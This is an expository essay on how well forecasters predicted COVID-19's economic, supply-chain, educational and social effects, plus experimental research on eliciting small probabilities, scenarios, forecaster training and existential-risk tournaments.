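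Some people took inflation seriously in time. Kelly's review advised businesses to prepare either for runaway inflation or for a healthier economy, without saying which was likelier. In March 2021 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, gave a one-third chance to each of three outcomes: accelerating inflation with weak growth, a sharp slowdown as the Federal Reserve fought inflation, and strong growth without inflation. These probabilities were much more useful to a planner than a single figure of 2%, although one outcome can't show whether they were right.

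### Misleading comparisons with 1918 and 2008

Economists had no recent pandemic of this size to use as a base rate, so they used older disasters. Koelle and colleagues explain that the OECD compared the health crisis with the 1918 influenza pandemic, and the economic crisis with the 2008 financial crisis and the Great Depression. After 2008, output in the average member country took more than three years to recover, and the December 2020 forecast projected a similar recovery.

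Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor's study of pandemics since the 14th century led them to expect that COVID-19 would cause economic weakness that could last for decades. In UC Davis' *Did Economic Predictions of COVID-19 Pan Out?*, Jordà gives one reason this didn't happen. COVID-19 killed mostly the elderly, whereas the influenza of 1918 killed mostly people of working age. When a pandemic kills many workers, the survivors have more land, buildings and machines than they need, so investment pays less for a long time. COVID-19 left most of the workforce and most of the machines intact.

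Jordà also thinks that governments "overlearned the lessons from the financial crisis". After 2008, many economists concluded that the United States had spent too little on the recovery. In 2021 it passed a $1.9 trillion package, more than twice the size of the earlier stimulus. The comparison with 2008 may have led forecasters to expect too slow a recovery, and led governments that shared this expectation to spend more. The extra spending would have made the recovery faster and inflation higher.

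### The wider record on recessions

Economists had a poor record of predicting recessions long before COVID-19. In *How well do economists forecast recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Private forecasters as a group had predicted only five of the 153 recessions by April of the year before each one.

Missing almost every recession is less of a failure than it sounds. The countries and years in the study imply that an economy shrinks in roughly one year in ten, so a forecaster who has to name the single most likely outcome should predict growth almost every time. A forecaster asked for a probability could have said 10% in normal years and 30% when there were warning signs, and been calibrated. The study also found that even after a recession had begun, forecasters underestimated its depth until the year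 was nearly over, and that official forecasters were no better than private ones. Having to name a single outcome doesn't explain those errors.

Forecasters did only slightly better on recoveries. An and Loungani (VoxEU, 2020) looked at 151 recessions since 1990. About 70% lasted only one year, and forecasters had correctly predicted a recovery in about 90% of those cases. When a recession continued into a second year, virtually all of the forecasts from the previous April had been wrong, as had about 70% of those from October. Together, these figures imply that forecasters were right about 63% of the time in April and 72% in October, compared with 70% for always predicting a recovery.

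In April 2020 almost everyone predicted a recovery for 2021. An and Loungani still advised governments to prepare for a second year of recession and to avoid withdrawing support too early, as many had done in 2010. The advice was sound, given a 30% base rate for a second year of recession. But the recovery came and the greater danger was inflation, which prolonged support can worsen even when the odds justify it.

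### Which forecasts turned out well

Forecasters were most accurate when predicting a few days or weeks ahead. McAndrew and Reich's experts also predicted how many cases the United States would report by the end of each week. In the first four surveys their median forecasts were on average 51% too low, but over the next nine the average error was 2.5%. All 13 of their 90% ranges contained the outcome. Calibrated ranges would do so about a quarter of the time, so the experts' ranges may have been somewhat too wide.

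Over short periods, most of the people who will test positive have already caught the virus, so a new policy can't prevent those infections. Deaths come later than cases, so statistical models can use case counts to help predict them. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarizes two comparisons from Germany, Poland and the UK. Groups of people tended to forecast COVID-19 cases better than individual models did, but an average of several models forecast deaths better than the people did.

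Superforecasters had some success at slightly longer horizons. In early February 2020 they expected the world to report between 100,000 and 200,000 cases by March 20, and the total passed 200,000 on March 19, according to *Time*. In April they gave a 50% chance that California would have between 3,900 and 19,000 deaths by the end of June, and it had 6,082 (Gossett 2020, *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions*). That range was wide, and the company that employs the superforecasters chose the example.

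Good Judgment also tested whether its superforecasters could predict decisions. Its *COVID-19* (2022) scores nine questions about when schools, sports, travel and theme parks would return to normal. Eight of the nine Brier scores were below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 where a 50% forecast on a yes/no question gets 0.5. On April 24, 2020, some officials and journalists doubted that there would be any baseball or American football season that year. The superforecasters already favored a start in June or July, having considered how much money the leagues would lose by staying closed. Baseball began on July 23.

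These nine questions are among more than 40 the company asked about COVID-19. It compared the answers with remarks in the press rather than with scored rival forecasts. Still, the results suggest that some decisions are predictable when the people making them have strong, visible incentives.

The worst of the nine scores, about 0.3, was for the return of fans to German soccer matches. The superforecasters had settled on the right answer by early July, but they changed their minds in August after Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out an early return and the country's health ministers extended the ban to the end of October. Clubs admitted a limited number of fans in mid-September.

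Forecasts of deaths by the end of the year, output in 2020 and inflation in 2021 depended on many decisions about when to lock down, how much to spend and when to raise interest rates. Most forecasters assumed one set of decisions and did not estimate how likely the others were.

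## Forecasting secondary consequences: supply chains, schools and society

An economist forecasting a country's output in 2020 had to guess how its government would respond to the virus. Forecasting how much arithmetic ten-year-olds would fail to learn, or which factories would run short of parts, required that guess and several others.

### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster expects a pandemic to bring 10 weeks of high infection and schools to close for 2 weeks for every week of high infection. The forecaster also estimates that pupils lose 2 days of learning per week of closure, and that half of the loss remains five years later. Multiplying the four estimates gives a lasting loss of 10 × 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 20 days of learning.

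If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the uncertainty in their product depends on whether the errors are independent. When estimates multiply, the logarithms of their errors add. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of estimates. With four estimates, the result is uncertain by a factor of 2², or 4, and the range runs from 5 to 80 days. If the errors all move together, the factor is 2⁴, or 16, and the range runs from just over one day to 320 days, which is more than a school year.

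In a catastrophe, forecast errors are often correlated. If a virus is worse than expected, the wave lasts longer, officials keep schools closed longer, and more parents are too ill to help with lessons. Separate systems also fail at the same time. For example, closed schools keep nurses at home with their children just as hospitals fill up. But people's responses can also make errors partly cancel out. A government alarmed by pupils' early test results might reopen schools or pay for tutors.

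Each link is also conditional on the one before, so forecasters have fewer past cases to learn from at each step. They can estimate infections from many past outbreaks, but before 2020 very few countries had closed all their schools for months.

### Input-output models

The links between industries are better documented because statisticians publish tables of how much each industry buys from the others. An input-output model uses these tables to calculate how a shock to one industry affects the rest.

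Imagine an economy with three industries. Each month, restaurants sell $100 million of meals to households and buy $30 million of food from farms and $10 million of repairs. Farms also sell $70 million of food directly to households and buy $20 million of repairs. The repair industry sells another $20 million to households, so its total output is $50 million.

If households halve their spending on restaurants, restaurants buy $15 million less food and $5 million less in repairs. Farms, having lost $15 million of sales, need $3 million less in repairs. Total output falls by 50 + 15 + 5 + 3 = $73 million. In matrix form, if A holds what each industry buys per dollar of its own output and Δf is the change in final sales, the change in output is

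Δx = Δf + AΔf + A²Δf + … = (I − A)⁻¹Δf

Shocks also travel from suppliers to customers. Suppose illness keeps 40% of repair workers at home, and every customer gets 60% of the repairs it ordered. If farms and restaurants need repairs in fixed proportion to their output (economists call this a Leontief production function), both can produce only 60% of what they did before. If they can manage without the missing repairs for a while, their output doesn't change during that time.

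| Monthly output ($ million) | Before | Restaurant spending halves | Repair workers ill, repairs essential | Repair workers ill, repairs not essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 100 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Farms | 100 | 85 | 60 | 100 |
| Repairs | 50 | 42 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 250 | 177 | 150 | 230 |

A $20 million loss of repairs costs the economy $100 million if customers can't do without them, but only $20 million if they can. Stocks also delay shortages. A farm that holds 30 days' worth of spare parts and receives 60% of its orders can work normally for 75 days. With 15 days' worth, it runs short after about 37 days.

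COVID-19 disrupted supply and demand at once. *Simultaneous supply and demand constraints in input-output networks* (2021) reports that existing input-output methods gave infeasible results when applied to the pandemic in Germany, Italy and Spain. Newer models also include feedback that the matrix formula leaves out. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) simulates a hospitality shutdown month by month across 64 sectors. In the simulation, laid-off workers spend less on everything, some firms go bankrupt, and the government collects less tax while paying more in wage support.

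### A forecast of Britain's lockdown

In *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model*, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) describe a forecast for the UK that they released on May 21, 2020. Their model divides the economy into 55 industries and runs in daily steps. Each industry's output is the smallest of three amounts: what its available workers can make, what its stocks of inputs allow, and what customers want to buy.

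The team estimated each industry's loss of labor from the share of its workers who could work from home and the share of its jobs that were essential. For example, an industry where 30% of workers can work from home and 20% of jobs are essential loses 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of its labor. The team adapted its estimates of the fall in consumer demand from the US Congressional Budget Office's 2006 estimates for an influenza pandemic.

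To find out which inputs were essential, the team had analysts at the research firm IHS Markit judge whether each industry could continue for two months without each of its inputs. Steel companies buy from restaurants, presumably for canteens and for entertaining clients, so the fixed-proportions assumption leads to the absurd result that closing restaurants would stop steel production. Under the analysts' judgments, steelmakers can operate without restaurants but not without iron or energy.

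Pichler and colleagues forecast that UK output in the second quarter of 2020 would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The official statistics office first estimated the fall at 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast a fall of roughly 30%, and the median of other forecasts was equivalent to about 18%. In Pichler and colleagues' model, the direct shocks reduced total sales, including sales between industries, by 17%, and effects that spread from one industry to another increased the fall to almost 27%.

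By May 21 the quarter was more than half over, and the team's main scenario assumed a reopening policy very close to the one the government adopted. Like AIR's estimate after Hurricane Andrew made landfall, the forecast tested the model of how damage spreads, not anyone's ability to predict the shock.

Results by industry were less accurate. The original forecast was wrong by an average of 13.5 percentage points per industry, and a version revised afterwards with British data on stocks was wrong by 11.8. Errors in opposite directions must have largely canceled out to bring the national figure within a point of the outcome. The revised version gave these results:

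- **Cars.** Production was slightly above 20% of normal, compared with 63% in the model. Most factories closed voluntarily, and the model assumed that imported parts would never run short.
- **Air travel.** Output was 3% of normal, compared with about 50% in the model, which left out travel restrictions and assumed that much business travel would continue.
- **Scientific and professional services.** Output in one small group of these services fell to about 75% of normal, although the lockdown barely affected it directly. The model correctly attributed the fall to lost orders from other industries.
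- **Cement and plaster.** Production recovered with construction, which buys almost half of it, both in reality and in the model.

*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, examines whether the forecast was right only by luck. It combines six estimates of the labor shock with five assumptions about inputs. With the two largest shocks and fixed proportions, output fell by about 50%. With the smallest shock and any other assumption about inputs, the fall was 8 to 12 percentage points too small.

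That smallest shock came from a literal reading of Britain's lockdown rules. The original forecast used a list of essential industries based on Italy's, which better captured the British firms that closed without being ordered to. Its accuracy therefore depended partly on a guess about firms' behavior that the team had not tailored to Britain.

*Validating a dynamic input-output model for the propagation of supply and demand* (2023) applied the model to Belgium, using a survey of temporarily unemployed workers to measure the labor shock. This is a cleaner test of how shocks spread between industries, but forecasters can't get such survey data before a crisis begins.

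### Social scientists' forecasts of social change

Attitudes and politics have no equivalent of an input-output table. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann that tested whether social scientists could predict changes in attitudes and politics. In the first, 86 teams made monthly forecasts for the United States covering May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams, some of them new, forecast the last six of those months.

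The organizers chose subjects that theory linked to infectious disease or isolation. There were twelve measures: life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarization, and explicit and implicit versions of three biases, against Asian Americans, against African Americans and about women's careers. Every team received more than three years of monthly data. The organizers scored each forecast as

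error score = average size of the forecast errors / average month-to-month change in the past data

A score of 1 therefore means that the forecasts missed by as much as the measure usually moved in a month. In the first tournament, the scientists' average score was worse than 1 on nine of the twelve measures. This standard was harsh because it was based on data from before the pandemic.

A fairer test compared the scientists with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk that starts from the latest figure, and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the scientists were significantly better than all three on only one measure, explicit bias about women's careers. In the second, they were significantly better on five measures, all concerning racial or gender bias. But on polarization, the straight-line trend's average error was about half the scientists'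 average error.

Beating all three methods is a hard test, because nobody knows in advance which will do best. The scientists did better than the average of the three on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. They were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who saw the same data, though they did better on four measures.

In the first tournament, errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, although forecasts usually get worse further ahead. Many teams had predicted values close to the most recent figures, but several measures moved sharply at the start of the pandemic and then began to return to normal. With more data, teams that entered both tournaments reduced their average error score for the same six months from 2.54 to 1.99.

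Teams that used past data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. Having published on the subject or entered earlier tournaments also helped a little, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

The teams gave single figures rather than probabilities, so the tournaments can't show whether social scientists are calibrated. Some of the measures were also rough, because they came from Twitter posts or from volunteers who took online tests. Even so, the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict a disaster's social effects from theory. The same researchers collected psychologists' quick judgments in a companion study, and one of the researchers told PsyPost that both sets of results were disappointing.

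### How much children would fail to learn

In the spring of 2020, researchers forecast learning loss from the closest cases they could find. Brookings' post *The impact of COVID-19 on student achievement and what it may mean* (May 2020) based its forecast on historical data and past research. The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Education for All* describes two scenarios that researchers had modeled. In a "slowdown", pupils would keep what they knew but learn nothing new while schools were closed. In a "slide", they would also forget some of what they knew, as they do over the summer, and lose about 30% of their learning overall and at least half in math.

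In the first results, reported by TIME, the testing organization NWEA found that growth in reading was similar to other years but growth in math was lower. NWEA warned that the most disadvantaged pupils were probably missing from the data.

In November 2020, Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2021, *Achievement Gaps in the Wake of COVID-19*) asked 222 people, mainly education researchers, how far the test-score gap between elementary pupils from high- and low-income families would widen by the following spring. Before the pandemic, the gap was one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are. Almost everyone expected it to grow, and the median forecasts were 1.30 standard deviations for math and 1.25 for reading.

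Gamoran and Murnane (2023) wrote that these expectations had "unfortunately, been confirmed". Murnane had also co-written the forecast. The forecast was right about the direction but probably too high. In 2022 Megan Kuhfeld, James Soland and Karyn Lewis estimated that the gap between low- and high-poverty elementary schools had grown by about 0.20 standard deviations in math and 0.13 in reading, compared with forecasts of 0.30 and 0.25. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2022 estimates compared schools and the forecast was about families.

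By November 2020 the forecasters also knew that many schools had been disrupted for eight months. Someone forecasting in May would have had to predict how long closures would last. An international analysis quoted by LA School Report found relatively small learning losses in countries with the shortest closures and losses of 9 to 12 months of learning in those with the longest. Education Recovery Scorecard (2023) used data from about 7,800 American school districts to examine other possible causes, including staffing, internet access and local COVID-19 death rates.

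### Mapping dependencies without probabilities

Planners can find out what a system depends on without knowing how likely it is to fail. In the IHS Markit survey, for example, analysts rated about 15% of all possible links between suppliers and customers as critical and another 10% as important.

Pichler and colleagues used the map to test one industry at a time. When they cut the capacity of the repair and installation industry by 80%, the model's total output halved within a month, although that industry makes up less than 0.5% of the economy. The same cut to "other services", which make up 3%, reduced output by only 6%. A planner who chose between the two by size would therefore have protected the less critical industry.

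The halving is a simulated result, and the real loss would probably be smaller because the model fixes prices and doesn't let firms train their own staff to do repairs. Simple measures from the map also predicted the damage poorly. With the team's preferred assumption about inputs, an industry's size, purchases from other industries and distance from the final customer together explained less than half of the variation in damage. Reopening a few industries could even reduce total output, because they competed with others for scarce inputs.

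The simulations do support holding larger stocks. When the team halved every industry's stocks, output fell much further under the survey-based assumptions.

Toyota provides some evidence for this. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it traced its suppliers and asked them to hold two to six months' worth of computer chips. Reuters reported in March 2021 that these stocks had helped Toyota keep producing while competitors cut output for lack of chips. Toyota had prepared for another earthquake, but the stocks helped in a shortage with a different cause. They didn't last, and Toyota planned to make 40% fewer cars in September 2021 than it had intended. Toyota is also only one company, and people noticed it because its plan had worked.

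A map of weak points is useful only if someone acts on it. Exercise Cygnus had exposed the weakness of British care homes, but they were still vulnerable in 2020.

Planners also need a rough estimate of probability to decide how much protection to buy. If a stockpile costs $1 million a year and would prevent a loss of $20 million, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of needing it is above 5%. That chance includes shortages from every possible cause, and the planner doesn't need to know whether it is 10% or 30%, since both are above 5%. But if the stockpile would prevent a loss of $1 billion, the break-even chance is 0.1% a year, and no planner has a long enough record to tell whether the true chance is higher or lower.

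## Experiments on judging small probabilities and on using scenarios

When records are too short to estimate a probability, a planner can ask people for one instead. If the probability is small, the wording of the question can greatly change their answers.

### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast long-term risks, surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, says they came mostly from the UK and the US. The graduates first estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage.

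In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | First answer divided by second |
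|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered. The examples may have taught people what a tiny probability looks like, or they may only have suggested an answer. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that when the institute removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. He thought they might be badly miscalibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low. A cleaner test would use four groups, one for each combination of answer format (percentages or odds) and type of example (rare or common).

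The medians also exaggerate how much the group's estimates changed. If 100 people all say 5% and 60 of them then switch to 1 in 15 million, the median falls by a factor of 750,000, but the mean falls only from 5% to 2%.

When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, because most experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would lower an estimate of 3% to 1 in 20,000.

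Older experiments found the same problem with ordinary dangers. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people how deadly various illnesses were, using four formats that should give equivalent answers. For example, one group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with an illness die, and another estimated how many survive for each one who dies. For influenza, the typical answer ranged from about 6 to about 500 deaths per 100,000 cases, depending on the format. But people's estimates put the illnesses in roughly the same order in all four formats, which suggests that their comparisons between risks are more reliable than their numerical estimates.

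### Ignoring a danger and inflating it

Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found that people chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learned the odds by sampling. In one problem, people chose between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and a 25% chance of winning 3. The first option is worth slightly more on average. It was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds, but by only 12% of those who learned them by drawing sample outcomes from each option. The second group typically drew about 15 times in total, and someone who draws seven times from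 the first option has an 84% chance of never seeing the 32 points.

This experiment measured choices, not stated probabilities, and someone can state a probability of 2.5% correctly but act as though it were 10% or zero. But governments and companies mostly learn about disasters as the second group did, from a short period of experience that usually includes no disasters.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes an "end-of-scale effect" that biases stated probabilities near zero. Since no answer can be below 0%, random errors can overshoot a small probability by more than they can undershoot it. If the right answer is 1% and three people say 0%, 1% and 5%, their average is 2%. The median is still 1%, so it is less affected by this bias, although it can hide a minority who think the risk is much higher.

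People also differ in which numbers they consider small. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI on a New York Times podcast and then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 15%.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation for part of this inflation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

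P(A, B) = s(A)/[s(A) + s(B)]

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more vivid. Suppose "a war between great powers" has a support of 1 and "no such war" has 19, which gives a probability of 5%. If someone lists three ways such a war could start, each with a support of 0.8, the total support for war rises to 2.4 and the probability rises to 2.4/21.4, or 11%, without any new evidence.

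Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. One group put the share of deaths from unnatural causes at 32% on average. Another group judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, and their answers added up to 53%. The true figure was under 8%, so splitting the category made a large overestimate worse.

The effect grows with the number of parts. When Craig Fox asked basketball fans to estimate the chance that each of the eight remaining teams would win the championship, the answers added up to about 240%. Judgments of two alternatives usually add up to about 100%, as the theory predicts.

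Spelling out the parts of an event doesn't always raise the probability people assign to it. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples of a category could lower it, presumably because people then thought about weak cases instead of typical ones. The choice of examples in a survey about catastrophes could therefore push answers up or down.

### Scenarios and inflated probabilities

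A scenario adds detail to an event, and added detail can't make the event more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professional forecasters followed this rule. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off, and typically answered 0.47%. The second event can't be more likely, because it includes the first, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

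In an exercise Philip Tetlock describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists considered different ways Canada might hold together or break up. Only one of the outcomes could happen, so the probabilities they assigned should have added up to 100%. The total rose well above that as the specialists filled in the details of each scenario.

The effect was largest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes were more willing to take each story seriously, so they gave too much probability to changes that never happened.

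Dividing each probability by the total makes them sum to 100%, but they may still be inaccurate. Suppose the probabilities total 160%, and the estimate for one unlikely outcome rose from 2% to 10% during the exercise. Dividing by 1.6 lowers it only to about 6%, about three times the original estimate. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) discusses "coherentization", a more general method that adjusts a person's judgments until they obey the rules of probability.

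### The case for scenarios

Supporters of scenario planning reply that people who have never considered a danger start with too low an estimate, so raising it is the purpose of the exercise. An experiment on fault trees supports this. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram missing three of the main branches, including the ignition system. They should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems" to cover the missing branches, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

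In both the fault-tree and cause-of-death experiments, people gave possibilities more probability when they were listed separately. This led them to underestimate a common problem when its branches were left out of the tree, and to overestimate a rare cause of death when it was broken into separate causes. Listing possibilities therefore improves a forecast only if people had been giving them too little probability. Researchers can look up the true frequencies of car trouble and deaths, but for a catastrophe without precedent they can't tell whether a scenario has made the forecast more or less accurate.

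Scenarios may be more useful for improving plans than for estimating probabilities. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with transport infrastructure planners. After working through one scenario, the planners changed their opinion of an investment according to how useful it would be in that scenario. Those who worked through several came to prefer more flexible investments. This is a benefit if the scenarios cover the important dangers, but the planners' opinions depended on which scenarios the organizers had written.

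### Training, teams and averages

The largest experiments on improving forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team. It took part in four tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Mellers and colleagues report that thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that training, teamwork and "tracking" (putting the best forecasters together) improved accuracy in the first two years.

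The project randomly assigned people to a training course that took less than an hour and covered base rates, updating on new evidence, averaging and common biases. In each of the four years, people who took it had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than people who didn't. In the last year, forecasters who said they had compared an event with similar past events were more accurate than those who didn't, though they weren't randomly assigned to do so. Teams also did better than people working alone, by 23% in the first year, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

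Averaging helps too, but the average is often too close to 50%. If ten people with different evidence each say 70%, their combined evidence usually justifies a higher figure. The project therefore made its averages more extreme with a formula that Han and Budescu explain:

new p = p^γ/[p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

With γ above 1, every probability except 50% moves towards 0 or 1. Researchers choose the γ that would have given the best scores on past questions. The formula has far more effect on small probabilities than on moderate ones:

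| Average forecast | After γ = 1.5 | After γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

The choice of γ matters little at 30%, but at 1%, moving from 1.5 to 2 changes the answer by a factor of ten. The best value also varies between people. Han and Budescu looked at two professional forecasts of euro-area inflation for the same year. Given the actual outcome, the best γ was 0.62 for one forecast, which needed to be less extreme, and 3.91 for the other, which needed to be much more extreme.

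Zeros also complicate averaging, because a single 0% makes a group's geometric mean 0%, however high the other forecasts are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the institute's tournament, leaves zeros out of its typical aggregates, which avoids this problem but discards the most skeptical answers.

### Whether the gains extend below 1%

The project's results provide little evidence about how well people judge probabilities below 1%. Experts had chosen questions about events that seemed to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening, as Tetlock acknowledged in his dispute with Taleb. Even with 500 questions about events that each had a 0.1% chance of happening, there would be a 61% chance that none of them happened.

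Better forecasts on such questions would also barely change the Brier score. If a forecaster's average score is 0.2, a 10% improvement is 0.02. Correcting a forecast from 1% to a true chance of 0.1% improves the expected score by only 0.000081, about 1/250 as much. Training could therefore produce all of the measured gains without helping anyone distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

In a more encouraging part of the same research, Jeffrey Friedman, Mellers and others rounded hundreds of thousands of forecasts into coarser categories and measured how much accuracy was lost. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which was interested in forecasts of mass atrocities, that precise numbers were especially valuable for very rare events. So forecasters' small distinctions near the end of the scale contained information. But rounding 2% to 10% loses accuracy even if the forecaster can't tell 0.1% from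 0.001%, so the result doesn't show that forecasters can make distinctions that fine.

According to Morris, some advocates of precaution argue that if nobody knows whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. A commenter, Stan Pinsent, replied that people are probably more likely to say 0.001% when they mean something far smaller than to make the opposite mistake, because they rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%.

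Researchers can investigate this with questions whose answers they already know. During his interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez one such question: what is the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting? She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. The lightning example raised her estimate, whereas the examples in the public survey lowered estimates. This was a single case, and Karger said nobody yet knew whether examples improved such estimates on average.

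In 2024 the institute was running a large experiment on this question under Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger wasn't sure the results would hold up. Morris lists other possible tests, such as checking whether forecasters contradict themselves and having them forecast events in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities.

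A method that helps people estimate the probability of a bee sting might not help them estimate the probability of human extinction, because extinction has no base rate. An example can help people recall or guess the base rate for stings, even when that question is as unfamiliar to them as the one about extinction.

### Asking for quantities instead of probabilities

For questions about size, forecasters usually divide 100% among ranges that the researcher has chosen. Alternatively, the researcher can fix the probabilities and ask for the corresponding quantities, which are called quantiles. For example, the researcher might ask for the exchange rate that the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below, then ask the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

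Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared probability and quantile forecasts in a series of surveys with 1,147 people (*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*). If a format measures skill well, people who score well once should tend to score well again. The correlation between a person's scores in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with probabilities. Scores from three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy with quantiles and 17% with probabilities.

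Their simulations suggest why. Scores in the probability format bunched together when outcomes were close to what people expected. When outcomes were surprising, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on the right range could get a perfect score. This resembles the forecaster's dilemma, in which judging people on surprising events rewards the wrong forecasters.

Quantiles therefore seem better for finding skilled forecasters, but this does not show that those forecasters predict extreme losses accurately. The lowest and highest quantiles in the example question were 5% and 95%, which are far less extreme than a 1-in-1,000 loss. Some people also gave lower values for higher quantiles, which suggests they misunderstood the task.

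One advantage of asking people for the death toll that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of exceeding is that, unlike a list of ranges, the question doesn't reveal which tolls the researcher considers plausible. The tail is still difficult to judge.

### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners would first write scenarios to widen their view of what might happen. They would then attach clusters of short-term questions to each scenario, and forecasters would give probabilities that could be scored within months. As answers came in and forecasts changed, planners could see which scenario was becoming more likely.

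Suppose a planner gives a scenario a 2% chance. A short-term event has a 60% chance of happening if the scenario is going to occur and a 10% chance otherwise, so its overall chance is 11%. By Bayes' rule, the scenario's probability rises to 10.9% if the event happens and falls to 0.9% if it doesn't. If forecasters then raise the chance of the event to 30%, the scenario's probability becomes 0.3 × 10.9% + 0.7 × 0.9%, or 3.9%, before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

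Good forecasters can estimate the 30%, and anyone can check their record. But the 60% and 10% depend on how the event relates to a catastrophe that may never occur, so they are as hard to check as the original 2%. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology began using a similar approach, linking public forecasts of measurable trends to broader scenarios. Its work shows that the approach is workable, but doesn't show that changes in the short-term forecasts reliably warn of a catastrophe.

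The available evidence on that link is discouraging. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters in the institute's tournament agreed on many short-term questions but disagreed strongly about the long-term risks, so the short-term answers couldn't show who was right. In a later project on AI, 22 people looked for short-term questions that would settle their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. According to Karger, they expected the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point by 2030.

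In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. They proposed adding "intersubjective" measures, which score people on how well they predict other people's judgments. These measures can show whether opponents understand each other, but members of a group can predict each other's judgments perfectly and still be wrong about the world.

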